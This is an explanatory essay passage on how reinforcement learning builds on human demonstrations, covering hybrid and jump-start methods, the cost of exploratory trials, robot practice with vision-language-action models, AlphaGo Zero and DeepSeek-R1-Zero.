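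Song and colleagues use a small example to show what the new trials add. Going left from the start leads to a room where either of two actions earns 1 point. Going right leads to a room where only one of two actions earns 1 point, and the recordings don't include that room. An offline agent may know that it can earn 1 point in either room, but still go right and choose the wrong action. A hybrid agent can make the same mistake, but it learns from the result which action is correct.

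The team also tested Hy-Q on a harder lock, with 100 steps and ten actions at each. Any wrong action led to a dead end, so random choices would succeed with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In one set of recordings, the situations came from an optimal program but the actions were random. With these recordings, cloning and the offline method CQL both failed. Hy-Q solved the task with 500,000 recorded samples and at most 25 million new ones, a fifth to a tenth of the total the best method without recordings needed. It was therefore enough for the recordings to cover the right situations, even though their actions gave no direct guidance.

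Bad recordings don't always help. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) notes that when coverage is poor, learning from both recordings and new trials could be worse than learning from new trials alone. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that, in the worst case, no combination beats both ignoring the demonstrator and collecting data only with the demonstrator's policy, but it also proves that combining the two helps in some cases. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs* (2024) found that even 200 deliberately unhelpful recordings gave better coverage than new exploration alone in a small version of Tetris.

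In the corridor, C is infinite for the door route, as C\* was, unless the program can infer the door's value from something else. If it can't, the theorem guarantees only that the program will match the 10-step walk.

### Starting from where the demonstrator got to

An agent can avoid much of the exploration by starting partway through the task. In Jump-Start RL, a guide policy, such as a clone of the demonstrator, acts for the first h steps and the agent finishes the attempt. At first, h is close to the full length of the task, so the agent has little to do. Whenever the guide and agent together perform well enough, the algorithm lowers h, until the agent does the whole task itself.

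Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, prove how much this can save. On a lock-like task, a standard program that explores at random needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of steps, H. With a suitable guide, a simplified version of their method falls short of the best policy by at most the order of

C H^(5/2) S^(1/2) A / T^(1/2)

after T rounds of practice, where S is the number of situations and A the number of actions. C is now the largest ratio between how often the best policy and the guide reach the same situation at the same step. The guide's actions don't matter except for where they lead.

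Suppose the agent sets the 20 switches in order, and a wrong setting spoils the attempt. A guide that makes random errors on 5% of switches gets the first 19 right in 38% of attempts, so C is about 2.7. If the error rate is 30%, it gets them right in 0.11% of attempts, and C is about 880. A guide that always sets the eighth switch wrongly never gets past it without an error, so C is infinite. The agent would then have to find the last 13 settings itself, from 2¹³ = 8,192 possibilities. Changing one switch at a time in the guide's full sequence would take at most 20 attempts, but Jump-Start RL doesn't use what the guide would have done after handing over.

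Uchendu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick a named object from a table. The guide was a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations. They compared the method with the same kind of RL that had no guide but kept the demonstrations in its memory.

| Demonstrations | Clone (the guide) | RL without a guide | Jump-Start RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 29% | 54% |
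| 200 | 16% | 44% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 30% | 15% | 52% |
| 20,000 | 48% | 27% | 55% |

A guide that succeeded in only one attempt in 20 was almost as useful as one that succeeded in nearly half. Choosing the handover point at random gave similar final results but slower early learning, which suggests the positions matter more than their order.

The guide helped less when the agent already had plenty of data. In a large simulated maze, adding the guide raised an offline method's score after practice from 2.6 to 36.3 with 100,000 recorded steps, but only from 62.4 to 62.9 with a million. On a door-opening task with the full set of recordings, adding the guide lowered the score from 50.2 to 28.5. Uchendu and colleagues also warn that the agent can inherit the guide's biases, and that a guide trained to stand still could make learning slower than random exploration.

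An older method starts the agent from points in the demonstration and needs no guide policy. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, applied it to an Atari game in which random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They first placed the agent just in front of a key, where a single jump earned points. Once at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score from that point on, the program moved the starting point earlier in the demonstration. The agent next had to climb the ladder to the key, then jump over a skull to reach the ladder, and so on back to the beginning.

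If success requires N particular actions in a row, restarting from points along a successful demonstration takes a number of steps that grows as N² instead of 2^N. For N = 20, that is 400 steps instead of about a million, ignoring constants. The demonstration has to succeed, because restarting from any point after a mistake would never earn a reward in this task.

Salimans and Chen recorded a demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge that scored 71,500, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. The agent scored 74,500, a record at the time, by collecting more diamonds and using a key that they hadn't known would reappear after a while. It trained for two weeks on 128 graphics processors, and the team couldn't afford to repeat the run. When the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, its score fell to 10,000. The method worked much less well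 on the games Gravitar and Pitfall. Like LOLS, the method needs a task in which the program can restore earlier situations.

*Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that uses a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The VLA never controls the robot during training. It suggests movements for at most a fifth of the steps, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between its own movement and the suggested one. The agent can choose a different speed without penalty. The suggestions become less frequent as the reward improves, then stop.

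On nine simulated tasks with deliberately crude rewards, this agent succeeded in an average of 78.1% of attempts after a fixed amount of practice. Ordinary RL succeeded in 34.2%, and a version that penalised differences in size as well as direction succeeded in 35.3%. Results varied a lot between training runs, and ordinary RL did slightly better on one pick-and-place task. The VLA succeeded about 40% of the time on its own, and weaker VLAs with success rates near 10% also sped up learning.

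Without further training, the agent lifted a cube with a real arm in 70% of trials and moved one to a target in 80%, compared with 47% and 40% for the VLA. The comparison partly reflects their different inputs, because the agent received object positions estimated by a separate detector, while the VLA worked from camera images.

### The price of one trial

An agent that reaches a promising situation must still decide whether to try something new there. Suppose the demonstrated action succeeds 70% of the time. An alternative has an unknown success rate p, and the agent considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent drops the alternative at the first failure and adopts it after two successes in a row.

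The agent always makes the first try and makes a second with probability 1/2, so it makes 1.5 tries on average. It expects 1/2 a success from the first try and 1/3 from the second (the average of p²), or 0.833 in total. The demonstrated action would have given 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, so the trial yields 0.217 fewer successes on average.

The agent adopts the alternative one time in three. Adopted alternatives succeed 75% of the time on average, a gain of 0.05 per later use. Averaged over all trials, the gain is 0.05/3 = 0.0167 per later use. The trial itself loses 0.217, so it is worthwhile only if the agent will face the same choice more than 0.217/0.0167 = 13 times afterwards.

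The answer depends heavily on how good the demonstrated action is:

| Demonstrated action succeeds | Average cost of the trial | Later uses needed to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none (a gain of 0.083) | 0 |
| 60% | 0.067 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.217 | 13 |
| 74% | 0.277 | 83 |
| 75% or more | at least 0.292 | never |

A stricter test can be better. If the agent requires three successes before adopting the alternative, the loss from the trial falls to 0.2, and the trial is worthwhile if there are more than 8 later uses. By the third try, the alternative is expected to succeed 75% of the time, so testing it again is better than going back to the demonstrated action.

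A skilled demonstrator has probably tried some alternatives already, so an action missing from the demonstrations may be worse than a random one. If the agent's prior over the action's success rate p falls linearly from its highest value at p = 0 to zero at p = 1, two successes raise the estimated rate only to 60%. Adopting the alternative at that point would be a mistake. The calculation also assumes that the alternative's benefit doesn't depend on later steps. If it does, as with stepping up to the door, the agent has to test the whole route.

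### When a failure cannot be undone

In these examples, a failed trial wastes little more than one attempt. Setting off an alarm is worse, but the agent can recover from it. In the earlier example, where the door was equally likely to have an alarm or not, going through it once scores an average of 4 points less than taking the corridor. Knowing whether the door has an alarm then saves an average of 3 points on each later trip, so two such trips are enough to make the trial worthwhile.

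Irreversible harm is different because it also removes the later uses that might have repaid it. Return to the action that succeeds 70% of the time, and suppose there is a chance q that the alternative would destroy the robot on the first try. For each later use, the trial gains 0.0167 if the robot survives, and loses 0.7 if it doesn't. The gain can exceed the loss only if

0.0167(1 − q) > 0.7q

which means that q must be below about 2.3%. Above that, the trial isn't worth making, however long the robot would otherwise have worked. A longer future increases the possible gain, but it increases the possible loss in the same proportion.

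Recordings help only a little in estimating q, because a dangerous action that skilled people avoid is missing from them, just like a harmless one that nobody happened to try. The agent would need a simulator, a warning from someone who knows the risk, or a way to test the action at a smaller scale.

### Copying first and experimenting second

Researchers who study how animals and people learn from each other have worked on the same problem. *Model 18*, an online tutorial on the evolution of social learning, gives the example of wild mushrooms. Eating the mushrooms a healthy neighbour eats is safer than trying unknown ones.

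In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers published a model in which some individuals learn by trial and others copy a random member of the previous generation. Sometimes the environment changes and all the old behaviour becomes wrong. In the tutorial's example, everyone starts with a fitness of 1. A trial lowers fitness by 0.2 and finds the correct behaviour half the time, and correct behaviour raises fitness by 1. The environment stays the same with probability 0.9.

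Someone who learns by trial has an average fitness of 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. The first copier does better, with 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, because copying avoids the 0.2 loss from trials. But as copying spreads, fewer people find out what works now, and copiers increasingly copy outdated behaviour from each other. The population stabilises when 83% are copiers. Both groups then have a fitness of 1.3, exactly what the population had before anyone copied. This result is called Rogers's paradox because people usually assume that culture makes a population better off.

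*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposes a solution. A critical social learner copies first and experiments only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. In the same example, if everyone learns this way, about 91% acquire the correct behaviour and average fitness is about 1.87. The paper shows that this strategy always beats pure copying and usually beats pure trial and error. It can fail to become established if copying is very inaccurate or carries a much larger fitness penalty than experimenting, or if the environment changes very often.

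A critical learner must be able to tell when a copied behaviour is unsatisfactory. The man's route along the corridor always reaches the goal, so an agent that experiments only when a copied behaviour fails would never try the door.

*Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning* (Ehn and Laland, 2012) studies this weakness in a model where solutions have levels of refinement, as when a stone becomes an axe once somebody sharpens it and adds a handle. Critical learners tend to get stuck at whatever level they consider good enough. "Individual refiners", who copy first and then always try to improve the result, accumulate far more refinements over the generations.

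Always refining isn't necessarily worthwhile for the individual, though. If each further level adds less benefit than the one before, Ehn and Laland find that a learner acting in its own interest should stop at the level k where

ln(k + p/(1 − p)) − ln k = c

Here p is the chance of reaching each further level by experiment, and c is the cost of experimenting. With p = 0.85 and c = 1, k is about 3. In the same example, the population does best if everyone aims for level 6, because others can copy the improvements without repeating the experiments. Sharing also makes a trial more worthwhile in the earlier calculation. If 20 identical robots share the result of one trial, they recover its average cost once each has faced the same choice one more time.

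## Have robots outdone the people who taught them?

Trials on real robots are slow and expensive, so most robot learning begins with demonstrations and adds practice afterwards. Practice can make a robot better than the policy it first learned by copying people, or better than the people themselves, and the first doesn't imply the second. Suppose an operator who steers a robot arm by remote control folds a shirt in 60 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A policy trained to copy the operator takes 90 seconds and succeeds 60% of the time. After practice, the robot takes 65 seconds and succeeds 90% of the time. Practice has removed three quarters of the failures, but the operator is still faster and more reliable.

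### Marking actions as good or bad

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe RECAP, a method that the company Physical Intelligence uses to improve a VLA through practice. The improved model is also called π\*0.6. One round works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and may take over the controls to correct a mistake.
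2. A value model learns to estimate, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain until success. Each step costs 1 point, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty.
3. The program uses these estimates to mark each recorded action as good or bad.
4. The VLA trains on all the recordings, good and bad alike. Along with each situation it receives a short text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and it learns to predict the action that the person or robot took.
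5. When the robot next works, the program always supplies the positive text, and the VLA produces the kind of action that went with that text in training.

The marks come from the advantage over the next 50 steps, which is one second of movement:

A = −50 + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Here V is minus the number of steps the value model predicts are left. Suppose it predicts that folding a shirt will take another 400 steps. If one second of movement (50 steps) lowers the estimate to 330, then A = −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, because the robot did 70 steps' worth of work in 50. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the estimate rises to 450, A is −100.

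The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's actions in each round counted as positive. A positive action was therefore better than most, but not necessarily good. For T-shirts and shorts, where the cloned policy was reliable but slow, only about 10% counted as positive.

Training with these marks has much the same effect as the KL penalty described earlier, which multiplies an action's reference probability by a factor that grows with its advantage. Suppose one way of gripping a sleeve makes up 10% of the recorded grips and is marked positive 80% of the time, while the usual grip makes up the other 90% and is marked positive 20% of the time. The better grip then makes up 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, of the positive examples, so the VLA will use it about that often. A setting that strengthens the preference can raise this to 64%, but Amin and colleagues found that strengthening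 it a lot can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

RECAP marks every human correction as positive, whatever the value model estimates. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable, assuming that experts always make good corrections. If an operator rescues a shirt but adds a needless fold, the VLA will learn that fold as an example of good work. All demonstrations for a new task also count as positive at first, though the value model marks them in later rounds.

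Amin and colleagues don't think corrections alone are enough. Taking over a moving robot disrupts the task, the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and corrections do little for subtle qualities such as overall speed. Physical Intelligence's own account, *π\*0.6* (2025), adds that a person has to spot the right moment to step in, which is easy when the robot makes an obvious mistake but hard when it is only a little slow. The cause of a failure can also come well before the failure. A robot may struggle to fit the filter holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at the wrong angle. The value model can learn to lower its estimate at the bad grasp, before any trouble is visible.

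### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot. The table compares the final policy with the same model trained on demonstrations but without practice.

| Task | Time limit | Successes per hour after practice | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | up by half | over 90% |
| Fold button-up shirts | 500 seconds | more than doubled | below 90% |
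| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | more than doubled | over 90% |
| Assemble, label and stack boxes | 600 seconds | doubled | about 90% for folding and for labelling |

Practice also roughly halved the failure rate for button-up shirts and espresso. The amount of practice was modest by RL standards. The espresso policy had one round, with 414 attempts by the robot alone and 429 in which an operator made corrections. The T-shirt policy had two rounds of 300 attempts each without corrections, so its gain came from the robot's own practice. The box policy succeeded more often after each of its two rounds, but its successes per hour fell after the first and doubled only after the second. In a longer trial, the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

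These results show that practice can greatly improve a cloned policy, but the paper gives no speeds or success rates for the human operators, so we can't tell from it whether the robot outdid them. The T-shirt policy came close to the speed of the expert who recorded the demonstrations, which made it hard for anyone to offer useful corrections. Physical Intelligence says robots may "eventually" reach superhuman performance through practice.

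On the T-shirt task, the team compared RECAP with two other ways of learning from the same recordings. The first, a form of weighted cloning called advantage-weighted regression, succeeded fairly often but produced a slower policy, perhaps because it largely ignores low-weight actions. The second, PPO, is a common RL method that limits how far the policy can change in each update. Training was stable only when this limit was so tight that the policy learned little. PPO normally relies on fresh attempts by the current policy, which are hard to collect on a real robot. VLAC (vision-language-action-critic), an earlier system that also estimated the time to completion, used PPO. Amin and colleagues list it among methods for simpler tasks, such as moving a bowl or unfolding a mat.

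Another test asked whether RECAP could remove one specific fault. The team laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position from which the cloned policy often folded it with the collar facing down. An attempt now counted as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The main text says that this took no corrections, but the appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the robot's own practice.

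RECAP also depends on how well its value model distinguishes progress from failure. *SimPT* (2026) notes that RECAP scores the same recordings the value model was trained on, so the model may have partly memorized how each attempt ended. In one example, its estimate rose before the gripper had closed on the object. *SimPT* proposes dividing the recordings into five parts, scoring each part with a model trained on the other four, and then smoothing the estimates. In a large test, this correction raised success only from 76.5% to 79.4%, but in a set of 25 scenarios, the corrected version succeeded in 24 and standard RECAP in 18.

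### Editing the movements of a frozen model

RECAP retrains the whole VLA, which has billions of parameters, after each batch of attempts. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) wanted a robot to improve at delicate work within hours, so they left the VLA unchanged during practice and trained a much smaller network, the actor, to edit the VLA's movements.

A small network first learns to compress the VLA's internal description of a scene into a short list of numbers, called the RL token. A second network has to reconstruct the original description from the token, which forces the token to keep most of the information. During practice, the VLA proposes a movement for the next 10 steps, or a fifth of a second. The actor receives this proposal, the RL token and the robot's own position, and puts out an edited movement. A critic estimates the return Q from each edited movement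 a. If ã is the VLA's proposal, the actor learns to minimise

−Q(a) + β‖a − ã‖²

The second term pulls the actor towards the VLA. In the earlier example, where the dial's best setting is 3 and the demonstrated setting is 0, an actor trained this way would settle on 3/(1 + β), which is 1.5 for β = 1 and about 2.7 for β = 0.1. The program hides the proposal from the actor in half of the training examples so that the actor doesn't merely copy it. The only reward is 1 point for a success, but the discount factor makes an early success worth more than a late one, so the actor also learns to succeed quickly.

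Xu and colleagues chose four tasks that need great precision: driving a small screw with an electric screwdriver, threading a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable and plugging in a charger. Each task takes 30 to 120 seconds. The actor controls only the hardest 5 to 20 seconds, and the VLA controls the rest. The team first trained the VLA on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations per task. The robot then practised for 400 to 1,000 attempts, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of movement, not counting resets and other overhead.

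Practice raised the success rate for inserting the screw from 20% to 65%. The cloned VLA was already reliable with the Ethernet cable and the charger, but practice made the robot about three times as fast in the hardest part of those tasks. Success rates were lower when the robot did the whole task from the start, because of errors in earlier steps, but practice still raised them by 40% for the screw and 60% for the zip tie.

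In the Ethernet cable task, half of the robot's insertion attempts after practice were faster than every human demonstration. This is also direct evidence that the robot outdid its teachers, but only in speed and only on one part of one task.

The robot had also changed its method. The cloned VLA tended to approach the port, back off, adjust and try again, sometimes several times. After practice, the robot inserted the plug in one smooth motion. If the plug caught, the robot kept pushing and wiggled it slightly until it slid in. None of the demonstrations contained this wiggle. The pull towards the VLA's proposal allows such discoveries because it depends on squared distance, which is small for a small new movement, even one that nobody has shown. A KL penalty towards a policy that gave the wiggle zero probability would have ruled it out.

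### How much freedom the actor needs

The robot still needed the pull towards the VLA. When Xu and colleagues removed it, performance on the Ethernet task fell further than after any other single change. The actor then had to search through all possible movements, each described by 140 numbers, with only the critic's estimates to guide it. Replacing the RL token with a standard image-recognition network halved the number of successes in a given time. Hiding the VLA's proposals from the actor altogether did not reduce its final performance, but it slowed learning and caused more failures along the way.

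Too strong a tie to the VLA has a cost as well. The team tried four other methods on the Ethernet task, with the same amount of data for each RL method:

| Method | What it learns | Result on the Ethernet task |
|---|---|---|
| DSRL | which of the VLA's own possible movements to choose | reliable, but much less gain in speed |
| DAgger | to copy people's corrections | reliable, but no faster than the people |
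| Probe-Learn-Distill | a small correction to each single step | failed to learn well |
| HIL-SERL | a small policy of its own, without a VLA | failed to learn well |

DSRL picks the random numbers from which the VLA generates a movement, so the robot can do only what the VLA might have done anyway. This prevents wild errors during practice, but it also rules out most improvements that don't appear in the demonstrations. DAgger cannot make a robot faster than the people it copies.

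HIL-SERL combines a few demonstrations and human corrections with the robot's own practice. Xu and colleagues credit methods of this kind with solving difficult tasks within hours, so its failure here reflects the test conditions more than its general worth. The original system chose 10 movements per second inside a box that limited where the arm could go. In this test it had to choose 50 per second without the box, and the reward came only at the end. The RL Token actor chooses 10 steps at a time, so it makes far fewer decisions per attempt.

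Probe-Learn-Distill, the method in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), faced the same difficulty but did well in its developers' tests. It uses residual RL, which adds a small learned correction to each of the VLA's actions, and it caps the size of that correction. If the VLA would move the gripper 2 centimetres and the cap is half a centimetre, the gripper moves between 1.5 and 2.5 centimetres. The cap keeps early practice close to behaviour that partly works, though many small corrections can still add up to a different path.

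In the next stage, the original VLA starts each attempt, and after a random number of steps the corrected policy takes over and finishes it. The recordings therefore show how to recover from the awkward positions the VLA gets into. In the last stage, the VLA trains on these recordings by ordinary cloning, so it learns to copy an improved version of its own policy.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, this raised one VLA's average success rate from 93.4% to 97.2% and another's from 91.8% to 99.2%. A real robot plugged in and removed a graphics card for an hour without help. Xiao and colleagues also found that a VLA performed better when trained on the new recordings than on human demonstrations. This doesn't show that the robot does these tasks better than people, because a robot trained to copy a person can perform much worse than that person.

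### Learning from failed attempts

A failed attempt shows what went wrong but not what would have worked. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, argue that methods such as RECAP therefore learn mainly what to avoid. Their own method tries to work out a better action for each moment of a failure:

1. The program looks for a moment in a successful attempt with similar progress and a similar scene. If it finds none, it leaves the failure alone.
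2. The policy generates several candidate movements that suit the current scene but lean towards what worked in the successful attempt.
3. A second model predicts the result of each candidate, and a value model estimates how close each result is to success.
4. The program replaces the failed action with the best candidate and adds it to the training data.

The prediction models learned first from about a million video samples of people handling objects, then from the robot's own movements. For each task, the robot started with 25 demonstrations and had two rounds of 20 attempts. Across seven tasks and two robots, success rose from 40% for the clone to 81% for the new method. On the five tasks used to compare it with other methods, the clone succeeded in 41.3% of trials, RECAP without human corrections in 61.3%, and the new method in 85.3%. RECAP had far less practice here than in its original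 tests.

Chen and colleagues also tested the proposed actions by putting the robot back into 30 failed situations and having it carry out the candidates. The top-ranked candidate led to success 19 times, the middle one 10 times and the lowest-ranked one once. Training on randomly chosen candidates made the policy worse than leaving the failures uncorrected (52.0% success versus 62.7%). The method found usable corrections for all 14 failures that were close to a successful attempt, but for only 10 of 15 larger ones. It also proposed corrections in 3 of 8 cases where nothing could have saved the attempt.

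*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses failures only to decide what to practise. When a robot fails, the program takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and finds the ten most similar stretches in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet. The shared policy then trains on those stretches more often. With 96 robots pooling their attempts, success at packaging a phone rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, in 120 trials on robots that had not taken part in the practice. The policy copies only actions from robots' own successful attempts, so the method can make good behaviour more consistent, but some robot has to find that behaviour first.

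Using failures may matter most when successes are rare. In *EndoRSI* (2026), a robot learned to insert an endoscope. The first version succeeded in 2 of 21 attempts, and the second, which learned only from those two successes, succeeded in 8. After the program began to use the failures too, the next two versions succeeded in 14 and 17. A separate line of policies that learned only from successes never succeeded in more than 3. The instructions to the robot also changed between versions, so using the failures may not explain all of the improvement.

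*F4R* (2026) moves the practice into simulation, where failures do no damage. It recreates the scene of each real failure and uses RL there. On four real tasks, the policy succeeded 90% of the time in unfamiliar conditions, compared with about 71% for cloning aimed at the same failures with the same budget.

A robot doesn't always improve by learning from its own attempts, even when its failures are marked. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a chess-playing robot's policy succeeded 32% of the time when trained on 1,000 demonstrations and 60% of the time when trained on 10,000. The researchers then retrained the policy on the demonstrations plus an equal number of its own attempts. Neither copying the successes nor marking all the actions in the style of RECAP gave a measurable improvement over the demonstrations alone. Adding about 1,000 attempts with human coaching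 gave no consistent gain either.

### When the remote control is the problem

A robot may work faster than its demonstrations because the demonstrations were slow. *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) notes that even experienced operators move less smoothly when steering a robot than when using their own hands, and that people could often do the same job much faster by hand. The Ethernet robot was faster than people steering a robot, but nobody timed it against a person plugging in a cable by hand.

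Robots can beat this standard without any RL. *SAIL* (2025) presents Speed Adaptation for Imitation Learning, which runs a cloned policy faster. Simply speeding up the movements makes the policy fail more often. In *FreeSpeed* (2026), a cloned policy tested on four real tasks succeeded 93.8% of the time at normal speed, 77.5% at double speed and 11.2% at four times the speed. Arms lag behind fast commands, and the camera images are out of date by the time the robot acts on them. SAIL therefore keeps successive movements consistent with each other, tracks the intended path more precisely, slows down for intricate parts and allows for delays in the system. It reached up to 3.2 times the speed of the demonstrations on real robots and up to 4 times in simulation.

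A robot running SAIL follows much the same path as its demonstrators but wastes less time. It would never discover the wiggle, because it doesn't test whether a different movement works better. *SpeedTuning* (2026) uses a light form of RL, but only to adjust how fast a cloned policy runs. Many jobs may need only higher speed, and these methods avoid most of the failed attempts that come with practice. EgoSpeedUp takes its pace from recordings of people doing the task by hand, so its target speed is closer to how fast people can actually work.

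Remote control can limit an operator's success as well as speed. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) chose three tasks that operators could hardly do through a robot: moving a plate of round tomatoes, passing a marker from one gripper to the other and standing it on end, and pouring wine. Operators succeeded at most once in ten attempts. A coding program then wrote rules to filter the operator's commands, for example by preventing the plate from tilting too far, and revised them after each session. At one point, nine out of ten attempts got the marker upright but knocked it over as the gripper opened, so the next version of the rules held the hand still while the fingers opened.

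With the best set of rules, the operators succeeded in 70% to 90% of attempts. Policies trained on the recordings, with the rules still active, succeeded in 60% to 70%. The robots did far better than unaided operators but worse than the same operators with the rules. Their improvement over unaided operators came from the written rules, which drew on general knowledge about what makes tomatoes roll, and not from finding a better method through exploration.

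### What people still supply

All of these robots needed people during practice as well as before it.

| Method | Before practice | During practice |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | demonstrations | success labels, resets and, for most tasks, corrections |
| RL Token | 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations per task | success labels, resets, optional corrections, and the choice of when the actor takes over |
| *Learning from Failure* | 25 demonstrations per task | success labels and resets |
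| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | demonstrations and corrections | success labels and resets |

Resets take a lot of work, because somebody has to unfold the shirt or pull out the cable before the robot can try again. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) suggests that a robot could avoid most resets by choosing its next task to suit the state in which it left the last one. A robot that has just put a cup in a drawer, for example, can practise taking it out. The system also evaluates its own attempts. *HELP* (2026) divides the human work so that two people can supervise twelve robots. One corrects mistakes by remote control, and the other watches the robots and resets the scenes. A program sorts the robots' own attempts into progress, failure, idling and recovery, and discards the parts that would teach the robots to fumble.

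Some of the exploration also comes from human corrections. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP finds new behaviour only through the randomness of its policy and through what operators show it when they step in. If neither produces a better way of folding a shirt, the value model has no example of one to mark as good.

The success labels are the hardest to replace, because they define what counts as doing better. For RECAP, raters assessed several aspects of each attempt, and the team combined their answers into one label. In the ordinary T-shirt test, an attempt succeeded if the shirt was folded and in the right place within 200 seconds. The robot learned to keep the collar facing up after the team made that a condition of success.

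## Have game programs and language models outdone the human examples they began with?

The board game Go gave researchers an unusually clear test of whether practice can improve on copying. A program can start a new game instantly and the rules determine who won, whereas a practising robot needs people to reset the scene and judge each attempt.

### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate the moves in 100,000 games by top amateurs, then played against itself and learned from the results (Quanta Magazine, 2017). It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. In January 2017, AlphaGo Master, which had also started from human games, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

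Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, then removed the human games altogether. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned as follows:

1. A neural network looks at a position. It gives a probability for each move and predicts who will win.
2. A search program uses these estimates to explore 1,600 possible continuations. It returns most often to moves that have led to good positions.
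3. The program plays a move that the search visited often, and continues in this way to the end of the game.
4. The network trains to predict both the search's choices and the winner.

The search usually chooses stronger moves than the network would alone, so the network always has a better player to copy. Once the network has improved, the next search is stronger still. Apart from a term that keeps the network's internal numbers small, the training loss is

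(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

where z is the actual result (+1 or −1), v is the predicted result, π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. The second term is the log loss of behaviour cloning, with the program's own search as the demonstrator.

A program that learns by copying its own play could easily keep choosing the same moves. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, giving the noise a weight of one quarter, so that it may try any legal move.

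The team also trained an identical network on amateurs' games from an online server. They tested both networks on games between professionals.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network predicted human moves better than the self-play network did, and with the help of search it also played better at first. But the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours. The self-play network was also better at predicting who would win the professionals' games, though the human-trained network's training put little weight on predicting winners.

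After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. These margins don't measure how much harm the human games did. AlphaGo Zero's network design alone added about 1,200 rating points over the design that beat Lee Sedol, and a lead of 200 points means winning three games out of four. AlphaGo Master had the newer design, but it relied on hand-made descriptions of the board, which may have held it back. Perhaps a program that began with human games and then practised for long enough would have done equally well.

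AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned in a different order from people, taking much longer to learn ladders, a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early.

Few tasks suit learning by exploration as well as Go. Its rules are exact, so the search can work out the result of any sequence of moves without a real board. The winner is certain, although Silver and colleagues had to choose a scoring system designed for computers, since the usual human rules don't give a clear score if a game stops early. Trials are also quick to run. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, while the espresso robot had 843 attempts. Because AlphaGo Zero played against itself, it always had an opponent of its own strength.

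### Worked solutions and checked answers

A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers, such as maths problems with worked solutions. This is behaviour cloning in which each action is a token (a word or part of a word).

In maths and programming, a program can often check the model's answer, which makes RL possible. The model writes several attempts at a problem. Each earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. One popular method, GRPO, then gives every token in an attempt the same advantage:

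A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the average and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58, so training makes the successful solutions more likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they left out supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit the model's exploration. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, adds that people's written solutions often omit reflection and checking.

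During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Choosing the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The model also wrote longer and longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. The training settings imply about 5.3 million attempts, slightly more than the games AlphaGo Zero played in three days.

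R1-Zero was closer to the original AlphaGo, though, in that it did without demonstrations only in the last stage of its training. Its base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a great deal of maths and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The longer paper acknowledges that this earlier training allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could pick out the good ones.

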